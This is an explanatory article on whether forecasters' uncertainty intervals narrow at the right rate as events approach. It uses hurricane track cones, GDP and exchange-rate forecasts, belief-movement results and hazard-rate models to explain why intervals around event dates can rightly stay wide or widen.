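# Do forecasters' uncertainty intervals shrink at the right rate as events approach?

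## What an uncertainty interval is and what narrowing means

An uncertainty interval is a range of values that a forecaster gives together with the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. An 80% interval for next year's inflation might run from 1.5% to 3.5%. The forecaster then puts a 10% chance on inflation below 1.5% and 10% on inflation above 3.5%, so the ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the forecast. The width is the distance between them, here two percentage points. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a given stated probability. A forecaster who judges the uncertainty correctly and issues many 80% intervals will have coverage near 80%.

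Intervals normally get narrower as the outcome approaches because forecasters learn more. Whether they narrow at the right rate depends on both how unsure forecasters say they are and how far off their forecasts turn out to be, which may not change together.

US hurricane forecasts, for example, include a map with a cone that marks where the centre of a storm will probably travel. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters build the cone from circles around the predicted positions, each sized so that two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years would fall within it. Each circle is therefore an uncertainty interval in two dimensions, with a stated probability of 67%. Suppose forecasters are predicting where an Atlantic storm will be at noon on Friday. At noon on Sunday, 120 hours ahead, the 2026 circle has a radius of 200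 nautical miles (370 km). The radius shrinks to 95 nautical miles on Tuesday, 72 hours ahead, and to 39 on Thursday, 24 hours ahead. The predicted position also moves from day to day, so Tuesday's circle may lie partly outside Sunday's even if nobody has made a mistake.

The lead time, which economists more often call the horizon, is the time between a forecast and the resolution of its question. Sunday's, Tuesday's and Thursday's forecasts are fixed-event forecasts because they all concern the same moment on Friday, at ever shorter lead times. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, contrast these with forecasts at a constant lead time, such as a daily forecast of the temperature 12 hours ahead. Intervals in such a series are not expected to narrow, because the lead time never shrinks.

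The right width depends on the stated probability. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026) describes a second cone that the US authorities tried out in 2026, which uses ellipses that should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. A higher probability requires a wider interval even when the storm is equally predictable, so readers need to know the probability attached to each interval before comparing widths. The right rate of narrowing also differs from place to place. Between 120 and 12 hours ahead, the Atlantic radius shrinks from 200 nautical miles to 25, while the eastern Pacific radius shrinks from 138 to 25.

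### Quantities, yes/no outcomes and dates

What counts as uncertainty depends on the kind of answer a question requires. The forecasting site Metaculus gives examples of three kinds of question: what Germany's GDP growth will be in 2025, whether NASA's Artemis 2 launch will succeed, and when humans will land on Mars.

German growth in a given year is an example of a quantity tied to a fixed date. We can measure the uncertainty of a forecast by the width of its interval or by its variance, which is the average squared distance between the possible outcomes and their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and if the forecast has the usual bell shape, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the mean. Krüger and Plett calculate such intervals for a German forecaster who, in mid-September, expects growth of 2.1% this year and 1.7% next year.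 Past errors suggest an 80% interval of plus or minus 0.35 percentage points for this year and plus or minus 2 percentage points for next year. Newspapers often print the two forecasts side by side, though next year's is more than five times as uncertain.

When a question asks whether something will happen by a date, the forecaster gives a single probability instead of a range. The closer that probability is to 50%, the greater the uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the probability. This equals 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. It is again the variance, for an outcome that counts as 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The same number gives both the forecaster's best guess and her uncertainty, so she cannot adjust them separately. Augenblick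 and Rabin imagine someone whose probability of a Republican presidential win goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then back to 44%. Her uncertainty goes from 0.23 to 0.25, then to 0.17, then back to 0.25. She ends up slightly less sure than she began, even though the election is nearer. This need not be an error, because uncertainty is expected to narrow only on average, and surprising news can increase it.

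The Mars landing is a question about the date of an event, and its uncertainty is the spread of possible dates, for instance the number of years between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability are also date forecasts. A date forecast contains many yes/no forecasts, since the chance of a landing by the end of 2040 is the share of the distribution that lies before 2041. Nobody knows the lead time of a date question until the event has happened, and every year without the event is evidence about when it will happen, so the interval can rightly stay wide or even widen.

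### Level and rate

A forecaster's stated uncertainty is the spread they report, and their realised error is the typical size of their misses at a given lead time. Economists call these ex ante and ex post uncertainty. Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, points out that the two would match at every lead time if the forecaster knew exactly what process generated the data. Real forecasters do not know this, so their stated uncertainty needs to be checked against their realised error.

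We can check whether stated uncertainty matches actual errors with the error ratio, which is the average squared error at a given lead time divided by the average stated variance. A ratio of 1 means the stated uncertainty was right, above 1 means overconfidence, and below 1 means underconfidence. Clements and *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, instead divide each forecast's squared error by its stated variance and then average the results, which can be read the same way. Because the ratio uses squares, a value of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as the forecaster allowed for.

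The figures below are invented. Four forecasters predict the same growth rate and always make the same best guess, so their errors are identical. They differ only in the standard deviation they state, which is followed by the error ratio in brackets.

| | 24 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised error (percentage points) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Anna: too narrow throughout | 2 (4) | 1 (4) | 0.5 (4) |
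| Ben: too narrow early, too wide late | 2 (4) | 2 (1) | 2 (0.25) |
| Carla: about right early, too narrow late | 4 (1) | 2 (1) | 0.5 (4) |
| David: too wide early, about right late | 8 (0.25) | 3 (0.44) | 1 (1) |

Anna's intervals are half as wide as they should be at every lead time. If the errors have a bell shape, her 80% intervals catch only about 48% of outcomes. Yet each time the realised error halves, she halves her stated uncertainty. Her level is wrong and her rate is right, and anyone who knew her record could repair her forecasts by doubling every interval. A constant error ratio is the sign of a correct rate, whatever its value. (The comparison is proportional. In absolute terms her standard deviation falls by 1.5 points while the realised error falls by 3.)

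Ben never revises his range, so his error ratio falls from 4 to 0.25 as his errors shrink. No single correction factor would help him, because doubling his intervals would fix the forecasts made two years ahead but make the late ones worse. Clements found a milder form of this pattern among professional forecasters of the US economy.

Carla starts well but becomes overconfident. Between 12 months and 3 months ahead, she cuts her stated uncertainty to a quarter, while the realised error only halves. This is premature narrowing, a fall in stated uncertainty larger than the fall in realised error warrants. David's range also shrinks faster than the errors do, by a factor of eight against four, but it was too wide at the start and ends at the right width. Over the whole period, Carla's and David's error ratios both quadruple. We therefore can't distinguish them by rate alone and must also compare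 the level at each lead time.

Ben's case also shows why a single coverage figure for all forecasts is a poor test. If his errors were bell-shaped, his 80% intervals would contain about 48% of outcomes at 24 months, 80% at 12 months and 99% at 3 months. The average is 76%, close enough to 80% to make him look well calibrated. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel and leave overall coverage correct, and recommends checking coverage within groups of similar forecasts. To test narrowing, it is natural to group forecasts by lead time.

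Coverage can also be low because the interval is in the wrong place. An economist who is always too pessimistic about growth will miss often, even with intervals of a sensible width, and should move them up rather than widen them. Clements tests for this by re-centring each forecaster's intervals to remove the average error, then recomputing coverage. The error ratio needs the same care, because a steady bias increases the squared errors just as real unpredictability does.

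### How many forecasts it takes

One missed interval proves very little, because even a perfectly judged 80% interval misses one time in five. A hit is even weaker evidence. Ten forecasts are not much more informative. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are exactly right, they will contain six or fewer of ten outcomes about 12% of the time, and all ten about 11% of the time. With 100 independent forecasts at the same lead time, chance alone typically moves measured coverage by about four percentage points in either direction. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish 80% coverage from 60%, but hardly enough to distinguish it from 75%.

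Krüger and Plett's German data contain 1,307 growth forecasts from ten institutions, but they cover only 32 years, and forecasts for the same year are not independent because the same surprises affect them all. The pandemic, for example, caused large errors in all the forecasts for 2020 made before the middle of March that year. If all 1,307 forecasts were independent, the standard error of measured coverage would be about one percentage point. With 32 independent years, it is about seven. There are even fewer data at any one lead time, because the forecasts are spread over 525 distinct lead times, with an average of two or three forecasts at each. Krüger and Plett therefore assume that errors do not shrink as lead time grows, which lets them use information from neighbouring lead times. This assumption is reasonable for annual growth, but it means that part of the resulting curve comes from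 the model rather than the data.

### The interval score

Forecasters can also reach a target coverage with uninformative intervals. For example, a forecaster who predicts growth between −50% and +50% in four years out of five, and between 90% and 91% in the fifth, will achieve 80% coverage.

The interval score closes this loophole by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The inflation forecast of 1.5% to 3.5% has a width of 2 points, so it scores 2 if inflation comes in at 3%. If inflation comes in at 4%, the forecast misses by half a point and scores 2 + 5 = 7. A more cautious forecaster with a range of 1% to 4% would score 3 in both cases.

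The factor of ten means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the interval they believe in, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. Moving the upper end out by a tenth of a point adds 0.1 to the score for certain, and saves about 1 whenever the outcome lies beyond it. The addition and the expected saving balance when the chance of an outcome beyond the upper end is 10%, so the best upper end is the 90th percentile. Intervals with higher stated probabilities need a larger factor, such as 40 for a 95% interval.

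Krüger and Plett's results for US inflation show why intervals should be judged by their interval score as well as their coverage. They took 80% intervals from the averaged probability forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly survey of economists, and compared them with intervals built mechanically from past errors. The survey intervals covered 86% of outcomes and the mechanical ones 78%, so on coverage alone the economists look a little cautious. However, the survey intervals were on average 2.25 percentage points wide, against 1.25 for the mechanical ones, and their interval score was worse, at 3.35 against 2.66. Some of the extra width may come from averaging many people's forecasts into one. But when Krüger and Plett combined the forecasts in ways that gave shorter intervals, coverage fell and the scores barely improved.

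Forecasters who publish several intervals at once can combine the intervals' scores. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) describe the weighted interval score, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US collection of pandemic forecasts, adopted for its median and eleven intervals. The score is the sum of a part for width and separate penalties for forecasts that were too high and too low. They advise looking at scores separately by lead time, since long-range forecasts tend to have larger and more variable scores, which can dominate an average. Scores usually improve as an event approaches because the problem gets easier, so an improving score doesn't show that the intervals narrowed at the right rate. Anna's scores would halve each time the realised error halved, and so would the scores of a forecaster whose intervals were right all along.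 Checking the rate of narrowing still requires comparing stated uncertainty with realised error at each lead time.

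## How fast uncertainty about a fixed-date outcome should fall

Forecasters who expect to learn something before an outcome should also expect to be less unsure later on. If we measure uncertainty by the variance, we can work out how much less. Imagine an economist who forecasts next year's growth and will revise her forecast in six months, when new figures come out. Her eventual error, measured from today's best guess, has two parts: the revision she makes in six months and the error that remains after it. If she makes full use of the new figures, the remaining error averages zero whatever they turn out to be. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

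variance today = expected variance after the news + variance of the revised best guess

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. No variance is negative, so the expected later variance can't be higher than today's. The two are equal only if the news has no chance of moving the best guess.

So forecasters can't narrow their ranges without also revising their best guesses. Suppose the economist's standard deviation is 2 percentage points now (a variance of 4) and she expects it to be 1 point in six months (a variance of 1). Revisions must account for the difference of 3, so her best guess should typically move by √3, or about 1.7 points, over those six months. If her standard deviation falls from 2 points to 1 every year but her best guess typically moves by only half a point, either her early ranges are too wide or her later ones are too narrow. Revisions of that size justify a fall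 in variance of only 0.25, which would leave her standard deviation at 1.94.

The law holds only on average, so a particular piece of news can still raise the variance. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of an ordinary year, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a 10% chance of a crisis, with a standard deviation of 4 points around the same best guess. Her overall variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5. When she learns which kind of year it is, the variance falls to 1 nine times in ten and rises to 16 one time in ten. The average is still 2.5, because the news doesn't change her best guess. Something similar happened in August 2020, when the Survey of Professional Forecasters gave an 80% interval for US growth in 2021 that was more than 15 percentage points wide. Krüger and Plett calculate that the survey's growth intervals have averaged about 3 points wide since 1981.

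Augenblick and Rabin extend the result to any series of forecasts. Over any period, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in variance. If the series runs until the outcome is known, the expected sum equals the starting variance. They also show that best guesses without a stated range are not enough to tell whether a forecaster revised too much. A best guess that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times is absurd if the outcome has to be 0 or 1, but it could be quite reasonable if there were a tiny chance of an outcome of ten billion in either direction.

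### Belief movement in yes/no forecasts

For yes/no questions, a forecaster's probability p also determines the variance, p(1−p), which measures her uncertainty. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a consistent forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in p(1−p). When the probability goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q). A consistent forecaster expects no change on average, because if she expected her probability to be higher tomorrow, she should raise it today. Given p, the average of p−q is therefore zero, and so is the average of (2p−1)(p−q).

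Their example is someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. Suppose the first toss is heads and the second is tails. Her probability goes from 25% to 50% and then to 0%, so her movement is (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. This is more than her starting uncertainty, and her uncertainty rose from 3/16 to 4/16 after the first toss. Two heads would also give a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, her probability falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The four sequences are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, equal to her starting uncertainty.

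Uncertainty can even rise for most of the time before the outcome. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win only if he reaches election day without a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, his chance of winning is 12.5%. Each week without a gaffe doubles it, to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Uncertainty rises from 0.11 to 0.19 to 0.25, then falls to zero in the final week. Someone who saw only this campaign might think the forecaster was failing to reduce uncertainty, though every probability was right. But seven in eight such campaigns have a gaffe, which ends the uncertainty early in many of them, and the average across all campaigns falls every week.

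A single series can still provide evidence of too much movement. Someone who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, so if she updates correctly, her expected total movement (the sum of her squared changes) is also 0.25, whatever kind of news arrives. Augenblick and Rabin prove that she has less than a 5% chance of a total above 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Nine swings between 30% and 70% total 1.44, which is above the second figure but not the first. A single calm series can't show that a forecaster moved too little. If the politician runs a tiny risk of a gaffe every day for a year, his chance of winning can rise from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. Finding too little movement takes many series, as does measuring a moderate excess like the 20% Augenblick and Rabin found among forecasters in a geopolitical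 tournament.

A forecaster can pass this test without being well informed. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who misses news still satisfies the identity, because her forecast does not change and she does not become more certain. How fast intervals should narrow therefore depends on what the forecaster learns and when. An economist who reads the statistics every week should narrow her intervals sooner than one who reads them once a year, and both can have an error ratio of 1 at every lead time.

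### Exchange rates and annual growth

In the simplest case, news arrives at a steady pace. In a random walk, each day's change is independent of all earlier changes, and the best forecast for any later date is today's value. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* gives the example of the euro's price in dollars, which typically changed by 0.778 US cents a day between 1999 and 2014. The error of a forecast is the sum of the daily changes between now and the target date. Since the variances of independent changes add, the variance of the error is proportional to the number of days left, and its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of that number.

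This gives an 80% interval of about ±10 cents at 100 trading days ahead, ±5 cents at 25 days, ±2 cents at four days and ±1 cent on the last day. The interval takes 75 days to lose half its width, but only another 19 to halve again. A forecaster who narrowed it in step with the calendar would be at ±5 cents after 50 days, when the right figure is ±7, and would have an error ratio of 2. (Real exchange rates are less tidy. The euro's daily swings were larger in some years than in others, so forecasters might do better to use recent data.)

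The square-root rule fails for annual growth because growth in some quarters matters more than growth in others. Annual growth compares a year's average output with the previous year's average. Growth in the first quarter of the target year raises output in all four quarters of that year and in none of the year before, so it has a weight of 1. Growth in the last quarter raises output in only one of the four quarters, so its weight is 1/4. Growth in the second quarter of the previous year raises output throughout the target year but also in three quarters of the previous year, so its weight is also 1/4. Clements therefore approximates annual growth as a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, from the second quarter of the previous year to the last quarter of the target year, with weights of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4.

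Clements then assumes that quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, so until a quarter is over, forecasters can't predict its growth better than by using the long-run average. The remaining variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights of the quarters still unknown. In sixteenths, the squared weights are 1, 4, 9, 16, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 44. In the last quarter of the target year, only the final 1 remains, so the standard deviation is √(1/44), or about 15%, of its starting value. The last column below shows what the square-root rule would give.

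| Forecast made in | Quarters ahead | Variance left | Standard deviation left | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year, Q1 | 8 | 44/44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Previous year, Q2 | 7 | 44/44 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous year, Q3 | 6 | 43/44 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Previous year, Q4 | 5 | 39/44 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Target year, Q1 | 4 | 30/44 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Target year, Q2 | 3 | 14/44 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
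| Target year, Q3 | 2 | 5/44 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Target year, Q4 | 1 | 1/44 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The standard deviation barely falls in the first six months, because the quarters that end during that time have little or no weight. Then, within nine months, it falls from 94% of its starting value to 34%. The largest drop comes when growth in the first quarter of the target year becomes known, since that quarter has the largest weight. By the autumn, little uncertainty remains.

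If an economist started with the right range and then followed the square-root rule, her intervals for the annual figure would be too narrow five quarters ahead (an error ratio of 1.4) and more than twice as wide as they should be in the last quarter (0.18). Economists call the influence of early quarters on the annual figure the carry-over effect. Clements suggests that forecasters may overlook it, which would help explain why their late intervals are too wide.

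The table is only a rough guide, because quarterly growth is partly predictable. The typical error of the average US growth forecast had halved by the first quarter of the target year, whereas Clements's simple model puts it at 83% of its starting level. Krüger and Plett's model for Germany allows for some predictability. It uses the same tent-shaped weights, spread over 103 weeks, but a strong week makes another strong week more likely, and forecasters see only a noisy measure of output. In this model the typical error hardly changes until about 80 weeks before the end of the target year. It falls steeply, and almost in a straight line, between about 70 and 20 weeks, then is nearly flat over the last ten. It never reaches zero, because the official GDP figure comes out only after the year ends. Krüger and Plett chose the model's settings to match the actual errors of German forecasts, so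 the good fit is not an independent test. But the flat ends and steep middle come mainly from the weights.

This explains why the mid-September interval they derive from past errors is more than five times as wide for next year's growth as for the current year's. The square-root rule would make it only about twice as wide, since 67 weeks remain for next year's forecast and 15 for this year's. Next year's forecast is still near the start of the period when uncertainty falls fastest, while this year's is already past the end of it.

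### Why the average interval can widen

The law of total variance guarantees that variance will fall on average, but the width of an interval need not. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit, which would cost it €100 million, and will pay nothing if it wins. In millions of euros, the variance is 100² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 475. Next month a judge will decide whether the case can go ahead. There is a 10% chance that she will allow it, which would raise the chance of losing to 50%. Otherwise the case will end and the company will pay nothing.

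The variance will be 2,500 if the case goes ahead and zero if it doesn't, so the expected variance is 250. The remaining 225 is the variance of the company's revised best guess, which will be either €50 million or nothing.

By contrast, the 80% interval has no width today, because there is a 95% chance of paying nothing and the 10th and 90th percentiles are therefore both zero. If the case goes ahead, the interval will run from zero to €100 million. This has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected width rises from zero to €10 million, even though the company will know more and its forecasts are right at both dates. The expected interval score still improves, falling from €50 million to €10 million. Today's interval has a 5% chance of missing by €100 million, and the penalty is ten times the miss. After the ruling, the expected score comes entirely from the interval's width.

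An 80% interval can't widen on average if the forecast is bell-shaped both before and after the news. Its width is then always 2.56 standard deviations, and the average standard deviation can't rise if the average variance doesn't. Width is therefore a reasonable stand-in for variance when forecasting growth or exchange rates in normal times. But when a forecast includes a small chance of something very large, an interval that widens on average doesn't by itself mean the forecaster made an error.

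### Past errors as a practical benchmark

Forecasters rarely know enough about the process they are predicting to work out from theory how fast their uncertainty should fall. They can instead look up how large past errors were at each lead time and state that much uncertainty. Clements and Galvão (2017), in *Model and survey estimates of the term structure of US macroeconomic uncertainty*, judge economists' ranges by this standard. They average the stated uncertainty over many years before comparing it with past errors, because a stated range applies to a single forecast, while past errors describe average performance at a given lead time.

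The circles of the hurricane cone, which forecasters size from past errors, rely on the same benchmark. The table compares the National Hurricane Center's 2026 Atlantic radii, in nautical miles, with two simple rules that both start from the 120-hour figure.

| Hours ahead | 120 | 96 | 72 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual radius | 200 | 134 | 95 | 62 | 39 | 25 |
| Proportional to lead time | 200 | 160 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
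| Proportional to its square root | 200 | 179 | 155 | 126 | 89 | 63 |

The circles shrink much faster than the square-root rule implies. Unlike with an exchange rate, one mistake about a storm's position can keep adding to the error. If forecasters misjudge the storm's speed by a constant amount, their error grows in proportion to lead time. The radius shrinks even faster than that between 120 and 96 hours, falling by a third in a day. The shrinking slows close to the target time, and the circle for three hours ahead still has a radius of 16 nautical miles. This is partly because the final record of a storm's path is a smoothed line. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, it can differ by 5 to 10 miles from where the centre was at a given moment.

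Past errors overstate current uncertainty if forecasts have since improved. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors at 24 to 72 hours have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. In 2025, average errors were smaller than the previous five-year average by up to 14% in the Atlantic, with improvement at every lead time, and by 15–30% in the eastern Pacific. Circles based on five years of errors therefore tend to be somewhat too large, though they shrink gradually as new errors replace old ones. When the errors from 2025 replaced those from 2020, the National Hurricane Center made most of the Atlantic circles 4–8% smaller. The reduction was similar at most lead times, so stated uncertainty was lower overall but still narrowed at almost the same rate as lead time shortened.

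A shorter sample would adapt faster but would be less reliable, because the centre issued only 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, many of them for the same storm. Its forecasters have already shortened the sample, from ten years of errors when they introduced the cone in 2002 to five years in 2007.

The other weakness of past errors is that they give every forecast at the same lead time the same range. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track errors are smaller on average for stronger storms, up to 120 hours ahead. A circle that contains two-thirds of all storms is therefore probably too wide for a powerful hurricane and too narrow for a weak storm. Krüger and Plett's intervals have the same limitation, because their width at a given lead time hardly varies from year to year. They could not have widened in August 2020, when economists had good reason to be less sure than usual. Past errors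 show how wide an interval should be in a typical case, and a forecaster who states a much wider or narrower one should be able to explain why this case is different.

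## Why the interval around an event's date can rightly stay wide or widen

Forecasters of a quantity tied to a fixed date, such as growth in 2027, should on average become less unsure as time passes. It is tempting to expect the same when the date itself is the unknown. The argument runs as follows:

- As time passes, forecasters get more information.
- More information lowers uncertainty on average.
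- So each new forecast of an event's date should have a narrower interval than the last.

The statements about information are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them because the average covers everything that could happen between one forecast and the next, including the event itself. If the event happens, forecasters know its date and their uncertainty is zero. Anyone still forecasting is in one of the other cases, where uncertainty may have fallen less or risen. This is why uncertainty about the politician's election could rise for two weeks while he avoided a gaffe.

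The argument also depends on the event getting closer, and someone waiting for a volcano to erupt can't know that it is. A year without an eruption rules out the earliest dates, so the expected date moves later, perhaps by a year or more. As far as anyone can tell, the eruption may be as distant as before.

### Hazard rates and remaining time

The remaining time is the time from now until an event that has not yet happened. Its interval is exactly as wide as the interval for the event's date, because adding today's date to both ends doesn't change the width. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the chance of the event in the next month is a little under 1%.

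The table compares three forecasts that start with an expected wait of ten years. In each case the forecaster learns nothing for five years except that the event has not happened. The Lomax is a standard heavy-tailed distribution, with very long waits much more likely than under the exponential.

| | Exponential, mean 10 | Uniform over 20 years | Lomax, shape 2, scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no event by year t | e^(−t/10) | 1 − t/20 | (10/(10+t))² |
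| Hazard rate at year t | 1/10 | 1/(20−t) | 2/(10+t) |
| Width of 80% interval at year t | 10 × ln 9 | 0.8 × (20−t) | 2.108 × (10+t) |
| Remaining time at the start, 80% interval | 1.1 to 23.0 years | 2.0 to 18.0 years | 0.5 to 21.6 years |
| Width at the start | 22.0 | 16.0 | 21.1 |
| Remaining time after five years, 80% interval | 1.1 to 23.0 years | 1.5 to 13.5 years | 0.8 to 32.4 years |
| Width after five years | 22.0 | 12.0 | 31.6 |

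After the same five years without the event, the exponential interval is unchanged, the uniform one is 25% narrower and the Lomax one is 50% wider. The expected remaining time, which statisticians call the mean residual life, starts at 10 years for all three. It stays at 10 for the exponential, falls to 7.5 for the uniform and rises to 15 for the Lomax.

The difference comes from the hazard rate. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the general formula: the chance of no event by a given time is e^(−A), where A is the area under the hazard curve up to that time. The 10th percentile of the remaining time comes when the hazard accumulated since the forecast date reaches 0.105, and the 90th when it reaches 2.303. The width of an 80% interval is the time it takes to accumulate the difference, 2.197. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year, this takes about 22 years whatever the forecast date.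 A later forecast has a narrower interval if the hazard rate is rising, because the hazard accumulates faster, and a wider one if the rate is falling.

This is true of every interval, whatever its stated probability. *New aging properties of the Clayton-Oakes model based on multivariate dispersion* (Arias-Nicolás, Mulero and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theorem, which goes back to work in the 1990s that includes *Characterizations of the IFR and DFR aging notions* (Pellerey and Shaked, 1997). The distance between any two percentiles of the remaining time never grows if and only if the hazard rate never falls, and never shrinks if and only if the hazard rate never rises. So a rule that the interval around a date must always narrow is correct only if the event never becomes less likely with another year of waiting. That is sometimes true, but a forecaster has to argue for it.

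The expected remaining time can also fall at first and then rise as the wait goes on. Sornette and Knopoff calculated it for a range of distributions in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, and found this pattern under the lognormal, a common choice for waiting times. The expected remaining time stays constant only under the exponential.

### Where the missing uncertainty goes

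This is consistent with the law of total variance. In the exponential example, the variance of the date is 100 at the start. The event has a 39% chance of happening within five years, which reduces the variance to zero, and a 61% chance of not happening by then, which leaves the variance at 100. The expected variance after five years is about 61. The other 39 is the variance of the revised best guess, which is either the actual date or, if nothing has happened, year 15.

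The best guess is right on average too. If the event hasn't happened after five years, the guess moves five years later. If it happens within those five years, it does so on average at year 2.3, almost eight years earlier than the original guess. These revisions cancel when weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who keeps moving the date later on a single question until the event happens is therefore not necessarily biased.

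The expected width falls as well, from 22.0 years to 13.3, if we count a known date as an interval of zero width. Even in the Lomax example it falls from 21.1 years to 14.1, because the event has a 56% chance of happening within five years. (The variance can't be used there because it is infinite at the start and stays infinite until the event happens.) If someone followed a hundred such questions, the average width would shrink over all of them, including those already resolved, but grow by half over those still open.

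### What each pattern implies about the world

A constant hazard rate fits an event that nothing leads up to, if the forecaster also knows how often such events happen. The usual example is the decay of a radioactive atom of a known isotope. The atom doesn't wear out, so the expected remaining wait is the same however long it has already lasted.

The uniform distribution fits a task in which people work through a fixed set of possibilities at a steady rate. For example, a ship might search an area of seabed for a wreck, covering one-twentieth of the area each year. If the wreck is certainly there and the sonar can't miss it, the chance of finding it rises from 1 in 20 in the first year to 1 in 15 in the sixth and 100% in the last, because each empty strip leaves fewer places to look.

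A small doubt about whether the task is possible can change this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the wreck lies outside the search area, where nobody will ever find it. The 80% interval is 16.8 years wide at the start and narrows to 8.8 years after ten fruitless years, much as before. But the chance that the wreck is elsewhere rises as the search continues, and it passes 10% during the eleventh year. The 90th percentile is then "never", so the interval has no upper end. Ord notes more generally that if something might last forever, the chance that it will rises the longer it has lasted.

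### How doubt about the hazard rate produces a heavy tail

More often the forecaster thinks the event will happen eventually but doesn't know how hard it is to bring about. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a cure and thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, or hard, with a rate of 2%. The chance of five years without success is 37% if the problem is easy and 90% if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is easy falls from 50% to 29% after five years without success, and to 14% after ten. The hazard rate averaged over both possibilities falls from 11% a year to 7% and then to less than 5%. The 80% interval widens from 79.5 years to 96.5 over the first five years.

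The interval widens because the laboratory has learned that the problem was probably hard from the start, not because the problem has become harder or either possible rate has changed. The widening eventually stops at about 110 years, the width for a constant rate of 2%, because the laboratory has ruled out any slower rate. Ord shows that the widening continues indefinitely only if the true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

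The Lomax example meets that condition. It arises when the event has a constant but unknown rate λ and the forecaster's probability density for λ is proportional to λe^(−10λ), which gives an average rate of 0.2 per year. After t years without the event, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by e^(−λt), the chance of such a wait at rate λ. The new density has the same form, with 10 + t in place of 10, so the average rate falls to 2/(10+t). Dorsch's blog post *The Lindy Effect*, which shares its title with Ord's paper, gives this update rule for the whole family of distributions. The tail is heavy because almost all of the longest waits come from the slowest rates. The chance of a wait of more than 100 years is 0.8%, compared with 0.005% for the exponential distribution with the same mean.

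An interval can rightly widen even if the event becomes more likely every year. Ord considers hazard rates that grow as any fixed power of time, such as linearly, with an unknown scale between zero and some maximum. The distribution of the event's date still has a heavy tail because, as time passes without the event, the evidence that the scale is small eventually outweighs the growth. A laboratory that improves its methods every year could therefore be right to widen its interval. The effect disappears when the hazard rate grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in later life.

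In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan proposed this mechanism to explain why the air-conditioning systems on a group of airplanes seemed less likely to fail the longer they had run since the last failure. He proved that a mixture of things with different constant hazard rates always has a falling hazard rate. *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) uses this result to show that expected remaining life grows. Lindqvist reanalysed the airplane data in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2006). The times between failures fitted a constant rate for each system, and the rates differed between systems by about a third of the average. If anything, failures became slightly more frequent as the systems got older. The pooled data therefore made the equipment appear to improve with use, though no individual system was improving.

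The rate can also be uncertain because it changes, as it does for earthquakes. In *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence*, Corral measured hazard rates directly from worldwide earthquake records for 1973 to 2002 and from records for southern California. In both, the longer it had been since the last earthquake, the lower the hazard rate and the longer the expected wait for the next. In Corral's fitted curve for periods without a dominant aftershock sequence, the expected wait grows by about 40%. Earthquakes come in clusters, so a long quiet period suggests that a cluster has ended. *Earthquake Forecasting Using Hidden Markov Models* (2014) finds the same pattern in a model where a region moves between unobservable states, each with its own constant rate.

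This contradicts the common intuition that stress builds up until an earthquake is due. But Corral studied whole regions and knew of no conclusive study of individual faults, where the intuition might still be right. Sornette and Knopoff warn that after a long wait, whether the expected remaining time grows or shrinks depends on the tail of the distribution, where there are the fewest observations, and that a cutoff beyond the longest recorded wait would reverse the answer.

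### The Lindy effect

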